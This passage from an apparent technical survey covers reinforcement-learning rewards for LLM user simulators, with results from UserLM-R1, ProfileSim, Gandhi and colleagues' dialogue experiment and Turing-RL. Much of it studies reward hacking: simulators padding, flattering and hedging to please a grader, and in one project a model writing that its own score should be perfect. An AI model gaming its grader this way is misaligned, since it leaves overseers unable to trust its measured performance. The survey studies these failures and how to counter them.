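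Before each message, UserLM-R1 writes out its reasoning about what the agent is trying to do, which of the user's concerns are still open, what to do next, how the user's trust, mood and patience have changed, and what tone to take. It first learned to do this through SFT on generated examples, then trained with GRPO, using eight sampled replies for each prompt.

The reward has two parts. A rule-based score checks the format and penalises reasoning that is too short. The other part is the plain average of four rubric scores:

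- whether the reply fits the profile and sounds like natural speech
- the quality of the reasoning
- whether the reply carries out what the reasoning decided
- strategic capability, which means spotting traps and taking the initiative from the agent

Zhang and colleagues name GPT-4o as the test grader but don't identify the training grader or say how they weigh the two parts against each other.

In ordinary conversations, reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores for goal progress from 39.4 to 46.0 and for role authenticity from 90.3 to 92.3. In 220 conversations where the agent tries to manipulate the user, its strategy score rose from 56.9 to 60.0. Some of the larger improvements came without any reward. Letting the untrained model reason before replying cut its score for robotic tone from 86.4 to 31.4, and all the later stages lowered it to 14.1.

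Human evaluators provide better evidence, because their verdicts were not part of the reward. In 120 ordinary conversations, they preferred the 32-billion-parameter UserLM-R1 in 55 and its SFT version in 33. Against DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, UserLM-R1 won 44 and lost 48, although Zhang and colleagues write that it consistently did better.

The strategy reward can conflict with the persona. In one test conversation, the user is Chen Si, who is 26, works in e-commerce and tends to decide impulsively when time is short. The agent offers her a year of software for 99 yuan instead of 999, with two places left and a midnight deadline. UserLM-R1, playing Chen Si, asks if it's a scam. The four other models accept or show eager interest, and Zhang and colleagues count all four as failures.

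Her suspicion is plausible because she knows the trade and her profile says she checks for pitfalls. But the test as a whole seems to pick the people most likely to fall for a trick and then penalize the simulator for portraying them as falling for it. For each kind of manipulation, Zhang and colleagues searched their pool for the profiles that matched it best, and they describe false urgency, for instance, as a trap for people who fear missing out. Sellers use these tactics because they work on many real customers, so a simulator trained to resist them would make a manipulative agent look less harmful than it is.

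### One profile score for a whole conversation

Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, combined a persona reward for the whole conversation with quality scores for each message. Their simulator, ProfileSim, plays people in China who receive marketing calls about financial products. It starts from Qwen3.5-9B, learns from transcripts of real calls through SFT, and then trains with GRPO on groups of eight full conversations. The reward for message $t$ is

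$$r_t = 0.5\,P + 0.5\,(0.30\,C_t + 0.15\,D_t + 0.25\,N_t + 0.30\,B_t).$$

The profile score $P$ is the cosine similarity between the assigned profile and one that a separate model writes after reading everything the simulated user said. $C_t$ measures how coherent the message is with the conversation so far, and $N_t$ measures how much it sounds like spontaneous speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro grades both from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues rescale the grades to between 0 and 1. $D_t$ is 0 if the message is too similar to the user's previous one and 1 otherwise. $B_t$ is 1 if Gemini finds that the message raises the business topic assigned for that turn, such as how to repay a loan.

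$P$ has no subscript because every message in a conversation gets the same profile score. Each message gets its own advantage by the usual GRPO formula, except that the group's mean and standard deviation are calculated from the conversations' average rewards.

Suppose the brief describes the customer with the headphones as curt and distrustful, and the simulator plays out four conversations. The quality scores average 0.80 in each, and the profile scores are 0.95, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.75. Averaging the quality average and the profile score gives rewards of 0.875, 0.825, 0.825 and 0.775, with a mean of 0.825 and a standard deviation of 0.035.

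In the best conversation, the customer is curt in every message except one, where they gush that the agent has been wonderful, say they trust the shop completely, and ask for the refund. The profile-writing model still summarises them as curt and distrustful, so this message shares the profile score of 0.95. Gemini gives the message 3 out of 5 for coherence because the customer's attitude changes suddenly, so $C_t$ is 0.5. The message is fluent, new and on topic, so it gets full marks on the other three terms. Its quality score is 0.85, its reward is 0.90 and its advantage is +2.12.

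A curt message with the same quality score of 0.85, but from the weakest conversation, has a reward of 0.80 and an advantage of −0.71. Training therefore makes the gushing message more likely and the curt, in-character one less likely.

Over many groups this partly corrects itself, because messages that lower the profile score appear more often in weaker conversations, but the correction is slow. If the profile score would have been 0.97 without the gushing, the slip lowered the reward for each message in the conversation by 0.01, less than a third of the standard deviation. If the slip didn't change the written profile, training on the profile score would never correct it.

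Giving every message the score of its whole conversation can make a model worse at reaching its goals. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found this with a related kind of model, agents trained for social tasks such as negotiation and persuasion. Before reinforcement learning, the agent scored 6.76 out of 10 for reaching its goals in difficult scenarios. Training with shared scores lowered this to 5.61. When GPT-4o instead read each finished conversation and judged how much each message had contributed, training raised it to 7.21.

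ProfileSim is probably less exposed to this problem, because it compares conversations that start from the same profile and half its reward varies from message to message. Its profile score rose from 84.3% after SFT to 92.6% after GRPO, and its naturalness score rose from 4.46 to 4.97 out of 5. However, the same profile-writing model and Gemini rubric produced both the rewards and these test results. In spot checks, people agreed substantially with Gemini. Perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts real customers' messages and involves no judge, hardly changed (17.52 to 17.49). By this measure, the training didn't visibly harm or improve the simulator's ability to predict how customers talk.

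### Whether more terms close loopholes

None of the three teams removed one reward term at a time, so the most direct evidence comes from related work. In *Know You First and Be You Better*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier simulator, USP, on a similar profile score, again giving every message in a conversation the same score. A simulator can raise such a score by using the profile's wording in its messages. To prevent reward hacking, the reward also included a detector of AI-written text, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.8 for the profile.

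Halving the detector's weight from 0.2 to 0.1 led the simulator to use more of the profile's keywords (coverage rose from 44.1 to 46.8), but its similarity to real users' style fell from 46.2 to 38.9, slightly below the 40.0 it had before reinforcement learning. Here, the detector seems to have closed a loophole in the other reward term. But when the two terms had equal weight, style similarity was only 41.2, and consistency with the profile was no better than before reinforcement learning. If the detector simply protected style, giving it more weight should have helped, so some of the advantage of the 0.2 setting may be luck.

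ProfileSim's results suggest that reward terms can also work against each other. A simulator can satisfy the business term by spelling out its assigned topic. GPT-5, prompted to play the customer, raised the assigned topic in 62% of its messages, which averaged 45 characters. ProfileSim's messages averaged 11 characters. The naturalness term discourages long explanations, which may have kept the simulator from repeating its instructions. But its score on the business term stayed at 52% throughout GRPO, even though that term had one of the two largest weights among the quality scores.

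ProfileSim's reward is also a plain weighted sum, so a gain in one component can offset a loss in another. ARGUS discourages such trade-offs with a harmonic mean, and UserLM-2.0 does so by multiplying in a quality check. In a seven-message ProfileSim conversation, missing one business topic lowers the average reward by about 0.02, while a gain of 0.08 in profile similarity raises it by 0.04.

Each new reward term also introduces its own errors. ProfileSim's naturalness rubric lists filler words, pauses and self-corrections among the signs of real speech. In the sample conversation that Li and colleagues published, five of the customer's six messages contain the Chinese equivalent of "um" or "uh". The simulator may have picked up this habit from real calls during SFT, since people do talk that way on the phone, or it may have learned that adding an "um" is an easy way to raise its score. The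 near-perfect score of 4.97 is consistent with both explanations.

Yu and colleagues had both people and GPT-4o rate their agents. Compared with an earlier training method, rewarding goal completion alone raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.37 points and the human rating by 0.39. Adding rewards for maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge raised GPT-4o's rating by another 0.60, but the human rating by only 0.09. The gains held up with five different model judges and five different conversation partners, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated more strongly with people's for the final agent than for the others. The added rewards therefore probably did no harm, but most of the improvement they brought appeared only in model ratings.

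USP's second reward term came from a detector trained to recognise human writing, and it penalised a specific way of gaming the first. In *Sotopia-RL*, the model that already scored the goal also scored the additional terms. Adding a term scored by the same model rewards the simulator for more of what that model scores highly, and may do little to make it resemble a person.

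## When the judge's score rises and the likeness to people falls: the dialogue experiment of Gandhi and colleagues

In *Sotopia-RL*, extra reward terms raised a model's ratings of the agent much more than people's ratings. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) measured a far wider gap in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. A language model judge gave their simulator's replies increasingly high scores during training, but when two people compared the trained simulator's replies with real ones, the simulator won none of the comparisons.

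The simulator in this experiment read a conversation between two people, wrote the next message, and earned reward for resembling what the person had written. It had no brief, and the reward was not for completing a goal.

The result is still relevant to goal rewards, because half of this reward works much like goal coverage. For that half, the judge scored how much of the information in the real reply also appeared in the simulated one. The coverage reward of Gul and colleagues measures how many sub-goals extracted from a real user's messages appear in the simulated ones. Both measures can rise when the simulator says more, and neither falls when it adds something no real person would say. The experiment also had a real reply for every test prompt, which most work on goal rewards lacks, so the researchers could compare the judge's score with how people had answered.

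### Two rewards, with and without reasoning

*DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017) collected the conversations from websites where English learners practise dialogue. They are everyday exchanges between two people, with about eight turns of 15 tokens each. Because people wrote them as practice material, they are tidier than recorded speech or real chat. Gandhi and colleagues cut the training conversations at every turn to make 76,052 examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the real next message.

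Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, in four ways. Two versions learned from the judge's score and two from the log-probability the model itself gave to the real reply. In each pair, one version wrote out its reasoning before replying and the other replied directly.

The judge was another copy of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. It gave each reply one score for semantic similarity (whether it had the same meaning and intent as the real reply) and one for information completeness (whether it kept all the relevant information). Each score ran from 0 to 1, so the maximum reward was 2. Training used GRPO with groups of 16 replies and a weak KL penalty.

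Before training, Gandhi and colleagues had tested possible criteria on 50 samples that people had rated. They dropped intentionality and style because even the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 correlated with people's ratings at only 0.34 and 0.35. They kept similarity and completeness, where its correlations exceeded 0.5. Opus was too expensive to use throughout training, and Qwen's scores correlated with those of Opus at more than 0.5 on both remaining criteria.

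This is weaker support for Qwen than it may seem, because if both correlations were exactly 0.5 on the same samples, Qwen's own correlation with people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Without the style criterion, no part of the reward measured how a reply sounded.

### Higher rewards and fewer wins

| Training | Reasoning | Final judge reward (max. 2) | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
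|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Judge | No | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge | Yes | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Log-probability (SFT) | No | | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability | Yes | | −1.24 | 49.75% |

A log-probability closer to zero means that the model gave the real replies a higher probability. If the figures are averages per token, the untrained model gave a typical token of a real reply a probability of about 1 in 35. Judge training lowered this to 1 in 80 without reasoning and 1 in 27,000 with it. SFT raised it to about 1 in 6, and the version that reasoned and learned from log-probability reached 1 in 3.5.

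To measure the win rates, two annotators saw a conversation with the real reply and a model's reply in random order. They chose the more appropriate reply or called a tie. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would score 50%.

The fall in log-probability does not by itself prove reward hacking. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained another 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its success rate rose from 14% to 38%, but its perplexity on the reference answers also rose, from 13 to 35. The model got better at the task while giving less probability to all but its most likely answers.

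The −10.2 figure may also overstate the damage. A real reply can be likely after one line of reasoning and very unlikely after another, so an estimate from only one sampled line tends to be too low. For the mathematics model, using 32 lines of reasoning instead of one raised the average log-probability from −3.55 to −2.38.

The human comparisons are therefore the stronger evidence. A simulator whose behavior had merely become more fixed should still have won sometimes, as the untrained model did in more than a third of cases. Instead it won in none of the 100 samples, which would be very unlikely if its true win rate were above about 3%. The sample is too small to rank the two best methods, because the gap between 47.25% and 49.75% amounts to five judgments out of 200 (apparently counting ties as half a win) and could easily be chance.

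### What the judge rewarded

Gandhi and colleagues list several ways in which the simulators exploited the judge:

- very long replies
- repeated affirmation of details from the conversation
- needless clarifying questions
- several alternative replies in brackets
- word-for-word repetition of recent messages

In their published examples, the simulator without reasoning produces a long monologue full of side issues, and the one with reasoning is overly polite and keeps agreeing. Replies could be up to 1,024 tokens long, including any reasoning, or 70 times the length of an average message in the data.

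Most of these habits make sense as ways to cover several possible answers at once. Suppose the agent offers store credit for the headphones. Half of real customers refuse, 30% ask how long a refund would take, and 20% change the subject to the jacket. A simulator that always refuses scores 1 for completeness half the time, so it averages 0.5. A simulator that refuses, asks about the refund and brings up the jacket in one message scores 1 every time, although none of these customers wrote such a message. Listing alternatives in brackets also covers several answers, but more openly.

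The similarity score should have discouraged this, because a rambling message does not mean the same thing as "no thanks". But neither score can exceed 1, so a total of about 1.8 means that the judge's similarity scores averaged at least 0.8. The judge therefore scored similarity wrongly, although it was supposed to check it, and the reward did not cover style.

The researchers filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, but other exploits appeared. They had also tried different rubrics, and the models usually ended up hacking those too.

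Changing the rubric can reverse the exploit. In *OdysSim* (2026), a project that trained models to simulate people in 23 kinds of task, some judges subtracted points for each mistake. The models learned to give short, generic replies such as "I'm fine", which contain little for a judge to mark as wrong. In social role-play, where the judge scored several qualities of the interaction, a model inserted claims that its relationship score should be perfect. A detector flagged this kind of behaviour in 20% to 25% of cases.

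These problems could be fixed. A penalty based on the detector brought the flagged rate close to zero. For the short replies, *OdysSim* replaced error counting with a rubric and, in one group of tasks, added rewards for matching the length and wording of real replies, after which the collapse stopped. But the researchers could only fix problems they were monitoring, and the added rewards again required real replies for comparison.

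### Reasoning as an amplifier

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies whatever objective a model trains on. When trained on the judge's reward, the simulator that reasoned scored about 0.4 points higher than the one that did not, and it assigned far lower probability to real replies. Reasoning plausibly lets the model list what the other person might say and then plan a reply that includes all of it, which makes a short human answer very unlikely.

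The human comparisons can't confirm the amplification, because both judge-trained simulators had already reached zero. Reasoning isn't harmful in itself. UserLM-R1 sounded much less robotic when it reasoned before replying, even before any training. The simulator with the best results in this experiment also reasoned, but its reward depended on the real reply instead of the judge.

### Treating the reasoning as a hidden variable

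Without reasoning, maximising the log-probability of the real reply is the same as SFT. Reasoning complicates this, because nobody recorded what the person was thinking before they answered. The reasoning is a hidden variable, and the probability of the real reply is an average over everything the model might have thought first:

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the real reply and $z$ is one possible line of reasoning. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) had used this formulation for questions with known answers and estimated the gradient of the log-probability by sampling lines of reasoning that fit the answer.

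Gandhi and colleagues take a simpler route. There are far too many possible lines of reasoning to add up, but the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). This gives a lower bound $L$, which they can estimate from samples:

$$\log p(y\mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,\log p(y\mid x,z) = L$$

For example, suppose the model has two equally likely lines of reasoning, and the real reply has probability 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average probability is 0.25, whose logarithm is −1.39. The average of the two logarithms is slightly lower, at −1.61. Training raises the lower bound $L$, and the true log-probability can never fall below it.

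The model's weights affect both factors in $L$, the choice of reasoning and the probability of the reply after it. Applying the product rule, and using the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ to turn the sums back into averages, gives a gradient with two terms:

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla \log p(y\mid x,z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\log p(y\mid x,z) - b)\,\nabla \log p(z\mid x)\big]$$

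The first term is ordinary imitation, which makes the real reply more likely after the reasoning the model has written. The second is reinforcement learning on the reasoning, with the log-probability of the real reply as the reward. The baseline $b$ comes from the group of 16 samples, as in GRPO. Subtracting a constant from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It does not change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all lines of reasoning add up to 1.

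Suppose the real customer answered the offer of store credit with "no, back on my card please". In one sample, the model reasons that the customer paid by card and wants the money back, and the real reply then has a log-probability of −1.0 per token. In another, it reasons that the customer wants to be agreeable, and the log-probability is −2.0. Subtracting a baseline of −1.5 gives +0.5 for the first line of reasoning, which becomes more likely, and −0.5 for the second, which becomes less likely.

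In practice, a strong KL penalty made this training collapse, so Gandhi and colleagues removed the penalty. They also clipped extreme rewards.

### Why there is no judge to fool

In this method, the reward depends on a message that a person has already written, not on the simulator's own reply, so the simulator gains nothing by writing long or flattering replies.

Covering every possibility doesn't work either, because probabilities have to add up to 1. If customers refuse store credit in 50% of cases, ask about the refund in 30% and change the subject in 20%, a simulator that gives the three answers exactly those probabilities gets an average log-probability of −1.03. One that gives each answer a third gets −1.10, and one that puts 90% on refusal and 5% on each of the others gets −1.55. The real probabilities give the highest possible average. Any probability the simulator gives to a message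 combining all three answers is wasted, because no customer wrote that message.

The published examples suggest what reasoning added to imitation. In one, a child tells their mother about feeling ill. The SFT model's reply suggests that the child should perhaps go to the doctor, while the reasoning model's reply offers to call the doctor and stay at home. In another, someone's cat has run away. The SFT model's reply is a question about whether they know where she went, which the conversation had already covered. The reasoning model's reply expresses sympathy and mentions having a very cute cat too, which isn't clearly an improvement.

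The benefit of reasoning may be limited to short replies. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues used log-probability rewards on long mathematical proofs, a Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and the results only matched SFT. With short mathematics answers, the reasoning recovered after an initial dip, and the trained models predicted the answers better than SFT did. DailyDialog messages are short, so they may resemble the short mathematics answers, but a customer's message of several paragraphs about an order may not.

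### What the real reply cannot provide

The method needs a real person's reply to every training prompt. For a simulator with an assigned goal, the reply has to come from a conversation in which a person pursued the same goal and reached the same point. Most test briefs, such as those in MultiWOZ Challenge, have no such conversation. A goal-completion reward doesn't need one, so it can score a simulator on a new brief right away.

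A real reply also records what one person did, which may not be what the brief requires. If the recorded customer gave in and took the store credit, a simulator trained on the log-probability objective learns to give in. The objective doesn't refer to the brief, so a simulator that has to follow one would need an additional reward or carefully selected conversations.

Even where real replies exist, scoring a model against a single one gives a noisy reward. *RLPR* (2025), on training models to reason without a separate grader, found that the likelihood of a whole reference answer varied widely and reacted too strongly to small changes such as synonyms. A simulator that assigns high probability to "refund please" gets little credit if the customer wrote "money back pls". The advantage of log-probability rewards over judges hasn't held everywhere either. Wang and colleagues later found that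 a log-probability reward without the imitation term did worse than two judge-based rewards when another model evaluated the results.

### How much depends on the judge

The judge in this experiment was unusually weak, a 3-billion-parameter model grading a copy of itself. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which is encouraging, but the simulator had been trained only against Qwen. Similarly, UserLM-2.0 fooled the discriminators it was trained against but not a new one. A simulator trained against Opus might learn exploits that training against Qwen would not reward.

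Goal rewards with larger graders have reduced naturalness less. Mehri and colleagues' simulators lost little of it, at least by their grader's own ratings. The simulator that Gul and colleagues trained without a naturalness reward lost much more, but 42% of its conversations still passed as human.

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. The team also rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for matching real people's replies, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The scoring was meant to penalise both adding points the real person had not made and omitting points they had. In testing, a different grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the trained model higher than the untrained one.

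Then 111 people wrote replies to Reddit posts and rated how closely three models' replies resembled their own. The model trained on the judge's score came first for 27.9% of participants and the untrained model for 30.6%, a difference of three people. So the gain in the judge's score did not carry over to the human ratings, but those ratings did not collapse either.

The third model in that comparison came first for 41.4% of participants, and it was also trained on GPT-5-mini's scores. During its training, the judge compared both whole replies and separate descriptions of the person's state, such as their stance or emotion, with the real reply. The SFT models, which were trained by imitation, got the lowest scores of all the methods from the test grader because they matched people's tone but often took the opposite side of the argument. The human study did not include the SFT models.

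## Rewarding indistinguishability from a real user: Turing-RL

Both rewards that Gandhi and colleagues compared depend on what one person happened to write, although the same person might have written something else on another day. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Turing-RL to avoid this. Their reward depends on whether a judge can tell the simulated reply from the real one, regardless of whether the two say the same thing. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if an evaluator can't distinguish its answers from a person's.

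### The judge and the capped reward

The simulator imitates particular users. It receives a few of a user's earlier conversations, a short description of the user that another model wrote from those conversations, and the current conversation so far. It then reasons about what the user would do and writes the next message. The judge sees the same earlier conversations, the current one, and two versions of the next message in random order, one real and one simulated.

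The judge marks each reply from 0 to 1 on three criteria: whether it responds to something sensible in the conversation, whether this user would plausibly have that aim, and whether the style and length fit. It then subtracts penalties for copying the user's old messages, speaking from the wrong role, attacking claims nobody made, and sounding like a chatbot. The difference between the two totals determines a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply is definitely the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is). A score of 4 means that the judge cannot tell. The reward is

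$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

A score of 4 gives a reward of 0.5, and scores of 5 and 7 both give 0.67. Without the cap, a score of 7 would give 1.

Wang and colleagues added the cap because in preliminary runs the simulator had learned to write replies that the judge rated more human than the real ones, which they regard as a likely sign of reward hacking. Suppose four replies score 7, 5, 4 and 2. Without the cap, GRPO would give them advantages of about +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39, so most of the reinforcement would go to the suspiciously high 7. With the cap, the advantages are about +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, so the 7 is reinforced no more than the 5.

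The simulator still has an incentive to get from 4 to 5, though, because a reply that the judge can't tell from the real one earns less than a reply it slightly prefers.

### The length penalty

Training also penalizes replies whose length differs too much from that of the real reply. If $\rho$ is the simulated length divided by the real length, the penalty is

$$p = \min\left(\lambda_{\text{short}}\max\left(\frac{\rho_{\min}-\rho}{\rho_{\min}},0\right) + \lambda_{\text{long}}\max\left(\frac{\rho-\rho_{\max}}{\rho_{\max}},0\right),\ p_{\text{cap}}\right).$$

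For chat, a simulated message between 0.6 and 1.4 times the length of the real one isn't penalized. Outside that range, the penalty uses $\lambda_{\text{short}} = 0.40$ and $\lambda_{\text{long}} = 0.20$ and can't exceed 0.40. If the real message has 10 words, a simulated one of 28 words is twice the upper limit of 14 and loses 0.20. With a score of 5, its reward would be 0.47, lower than that of a message within the allowed range that scored 4.

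This blocks the most common exploit in the earlier experiments, where simulators trained on judges' scores wrote longer and longer messages. It also brings back some of the dependence on a single real reply that the method was meant to remove. On Reddit the free range is only 0.8 to 1.1 times the length of the real reply, so if the real user wrote 20 words, a 15-word reply is too short even if it is plausible.

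### One judgment in detail

Wang and colleagues published a complete example from training, in which a user asked where rain comes from and the chatbot explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. The real user replied "is it safe to drink the rain", and the simulator replied "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the simulator's reply a 3, for a reward of 0.33.

The judge correctly picked the real reply, and style accounted for most of the difference. The real reply got 1.0 for style and the simulated one 0.3. The judge's explanation was that this user "consistently types in lowercase" and often leaves out question marks. But five of the seven earlier messages shown to the judge begin with a capital letter, and six end with a question mark.

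If the simulator had asked the same question in lowercase without the question mark, and got the same 1.0 for style, its score would have risen to 4 and its reward to 0.5. One example can't show how common such mistakes are. But if the judge generally treats sloppy typing as human, the simulator will learn to type sloppily when imitating any user, including those who type carefully.

### Results with a different grader

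The simulator was Qwen3-8B, first trained to imitate real replies, each paired with generated reasoning, and then trained with GRPO in groups of four replies. The training grader was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is about fifty times larger. One version of the simulator was trained on PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries, and another on Reddit discussions. The test users did not appear in the training data for either version, nor did the two Reddit forums used for testing.

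Wang and colleagues also trained two alternatives from the same SFT starting point. Sim-RL rewards similarity to the real reply, using Wu and colleagues' scoring method without their separate comparison of the user's stance, emotions and other states. Logprob-RL rewards reasoning that makes the real reply more probable, as in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the test grader, gave Turing-RL the highest scores for human-likeness on both datasets, roughly 4.3 on chat and 3.7 on Reddit. Sim-RL did not significantly improve on SFT by this measure. Turing-RL also matched Sim-RL on similarity to the real reply, even though it was not trained for this, but it scored only about 5 out of 100 on chat and 3 on Reddit. The grading was strict, but the simulator still rarely made the point that the real user had made.

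Using Sonnet for the test makes some kinds of reward hacking unlikely, because Sonnet would probably not reward a phrase that only Qwen overrates. But Wang and colleagues give a single set of instructions for this kind of judgment, so both graders apparently followed the same rubric, and any loophole in it would work in both training and testing. For example, the rubric names dashes, semicolons, numbered plans and stock phrases as signs of a chatbot, so a simulator can raise its score with either grader by avoiding them. The two models may also share a bias, such as the one about lowercase typing.

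Sonnet's average was above 4 on chat, so the test grader rated the simulated replies as slightly more human than the real ones. The cap limited this effect but did not prevent it.

### The human test

People are a better check because they don't use the rubric. Wang and colleagues recruited 360 participants, who each read the histories of ten users and chose which of two replies each user had written. Every combination of simulator and dataset received 600 judgments, six for each of 100 users. The table shows how often people chose the simulated reply, with 95% confidence intervals.

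| Simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.49 ± 0.061 | 0.41 ± 0.045 |
| Sim-RL | 0.50 ± 0.055 | 0.52 ± 0.049 |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 ± 0.050 | 0.50 ± 0.051 |

On chat, Turing-RL beat both SFT (p = 0.044) and Sim-RL (p = 0.022). On Reddit, it beat SFT (p = 0.0095) but not Sim-RL (p = 0.61). Correcting for four tests lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.0125, and only the Reddit comparison with SFT passes it. The evidence that reinforcement learning helped on Reddit is therefore fairly good, but Sim-RL helped about as much there. The evidence that the Turing reward is better than a similarity reward is weaker and comes only from chat.

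It is also unclear that 0.57 is better than 0.50. If people couldn't tell simulated replies from real ones, they could only guess, and the rate would be 0.50. At 0.57, they chose wrongly more often than they would by guessing, which means they noticed some difference and misread it. By the standard of indistinguishability, SFT and Sim-RL were closer to the target on chat.

A simulator can beat a real person in these comparisons by always giving that person's most typical reply. Suppose a customer refuses store credit 60% of the time and asks about the refund the other 40%. A judge who knows the customer's history picks the more typical reply when the two differ and guesses when they are the same. A simulator that refuses and asks in the same proportions as the customer wins half the comparisons. A simulator that always refuses wins 70%, because it wins half the time when the customer refused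 and every time when the customer asked. The capped reward also favours always refusing. If a tie scores 4, a win 5 and a loss 3, always refusing earns 0.57 on average, while matching the customer's proportions earns 0.50. A log-probability reward would favour the accurate proportions.

None of the tests would reveal this kind of narrowing, because they score one reply at a time. Sonnet also rated how closely each reply fits the conversation and the user's known behaviour. On chat, Turing-RL's replies scored higher than the users' own, which is a hint of narrowing.

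A rate near 0.5 can also mean that the participants weren't good at the task. For chat, they had about 1,100 words of history per user and spent a median of 34 to 39 seconds on the page where they made their choice. On a subset of 50 users per dataset, Sonnet generally identified the real reply more often than the participants' majority vote did, except for Turing-RL on chat, where the two were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may be the less reliable judges here. Even if they are, that is a poor reason to rely on Sonnet instead, because Sonnet is most likely to misjudge a simulator trained on the same rubric.

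### The disagreement over log-probability

Gandhi and colleagues found that log-probability training brought a simulator's replies level with real ones, and that training on a judge's score ruined the simulator. Wang and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Logprob-RL did worse than both judge-based methods in Sonnet's ratings, so Wang and colleagues left it out of the human test.

But they did not test the full method. They dropped the supervised part of the original objective, which imitates the real reply, because training was more stable without it. What remains is the reward for the reasoning,

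$$r(z) = \frac{1}{|y_\star|}\log p(y_\star \mid x, u, z),$$

where $z$ is the reasoning, $y_\star$ is the real reply, $|y_\star|$ is its length in tokens, $x$ is the conversation and $u$ is the information about the user. The reply that the simulator itself writes doesn't appear in this formula. A simulator can reason well, ramble afterwards and get the same reward as if it had been brief. In the original method, the supervised part works against this by continually pulling the simulator's replies towards real ones.

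The published examples are consistent with that explanation. In reply to a Reddit post about Jared Kushner losing access to top-secret intelligence, the SFT model wrote one short sentence. Logprob-RL, which started from the same SFT model, wrote four sentences, including a question about whether there was a bigger picture. The initial SFT gave Logprob-RL some training in imitation, but apparently not enough to keep its replies short.

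The comparison also used Sonnet's ratings, and the main rating follows the rubric that Turing-RL trained on. A fair test would include the supervised part and ask people to judge the results. Until someone runs that test, Logprob-RL's poor results are weak evidence about the method that Gandhi and colleagues recommended.

Sim-RL is more informative about the other half of the disagreement. Its reward resembles the judge's score used by Gandhi and colleagues, whose judge-trained simulators won no comparisons with real replies, yet Sim-RL won about half. Sim-RL started from SFT, its judge subtracted points for unsupported additions, and that judge was probably the same 397-billion-parameter model, whereas the judge in the earlier experiment had 3 billion parameters. Any of these could explain the difference. Training on a judge's rewards therefore doesn't have to end in collapse, even when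 those rewards measure similarity.

Asking a judge to pick out the real user does not always work either. When Gul and colleagues tried it with a 9-billion-parameter judge, the simulator sounded less natural than with no naturalness reward. Turing-RL used a much larger judge, the user's history, a detailed rubric, a cap and a length penalty, and no experiment has separated their effects.

### What the reward leaves out when there is a goal

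Turing-RL doesn't assign the simulated user a goal. The judge gets the user's past behavior but no brief, so it can't check whether a reply follows one. A simulated customer who accepts store credit in a tired, plausible message that fits their history can earn as high a reward as one who refuses it. An invented order number also looks human. Under the rubric, the judge should accept a change of topic that the user might plausibly have made, so a customer who forgets the jacket and asks about opening hours could get the maximum score.

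Like other rewards for single messages, this one is poorly suited to catching omissions. Wang and colleagues tested their chat simulator on task-oriented conversations from the MS-TOD dataset, but again measured how closely it resembled the real user, not whether it completed the task.

Showing the judge the brief might help, as showing the discriminator the goal seems to have helped UserLM-2.0. Like log-probability training, this would require real conversations with known briefs. Where the real customer had broken the brief, the judge would have to choose between the reply that follows the brief more closely and the one that is more human.

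## What controlled experiments show about over-optimising a model grader

In Gandhi and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the judge's score rose during training, but people never preferred the finished simulator's replies to real ones. People compared the replies only after training, so nobody knows whether the simulator improved at first or when it began to get worse. Finding out requires a trusted score at many points during training. Researchers have collected such scores for language models that answer medical questions, follow instructions or solve mathematics problems.

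The way a grader's errors build up should carry over to user simulators, because many of those models were trained with GRPO on a language model's judgments, often against a checklist much like a list of sub-goals. But none of them is a user simulator, and most write one reply instead of holding a conversation. The number of training steps before quality falls will probably differ for simulators, because it depends on the model, the grader and the task.

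### The rise and fall of true quality

The standard design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided the cost of human ratings by using a reward model, a network that reads a response and outputs a score. They treated the scores of one 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two responses the gold model preferred. They then trained a language model to score well on one of these smaller models, and used the gold model to score its responses.

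The grader's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the grader. The gain peaks where the slope, $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$, is zero, which is at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. It disappears at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

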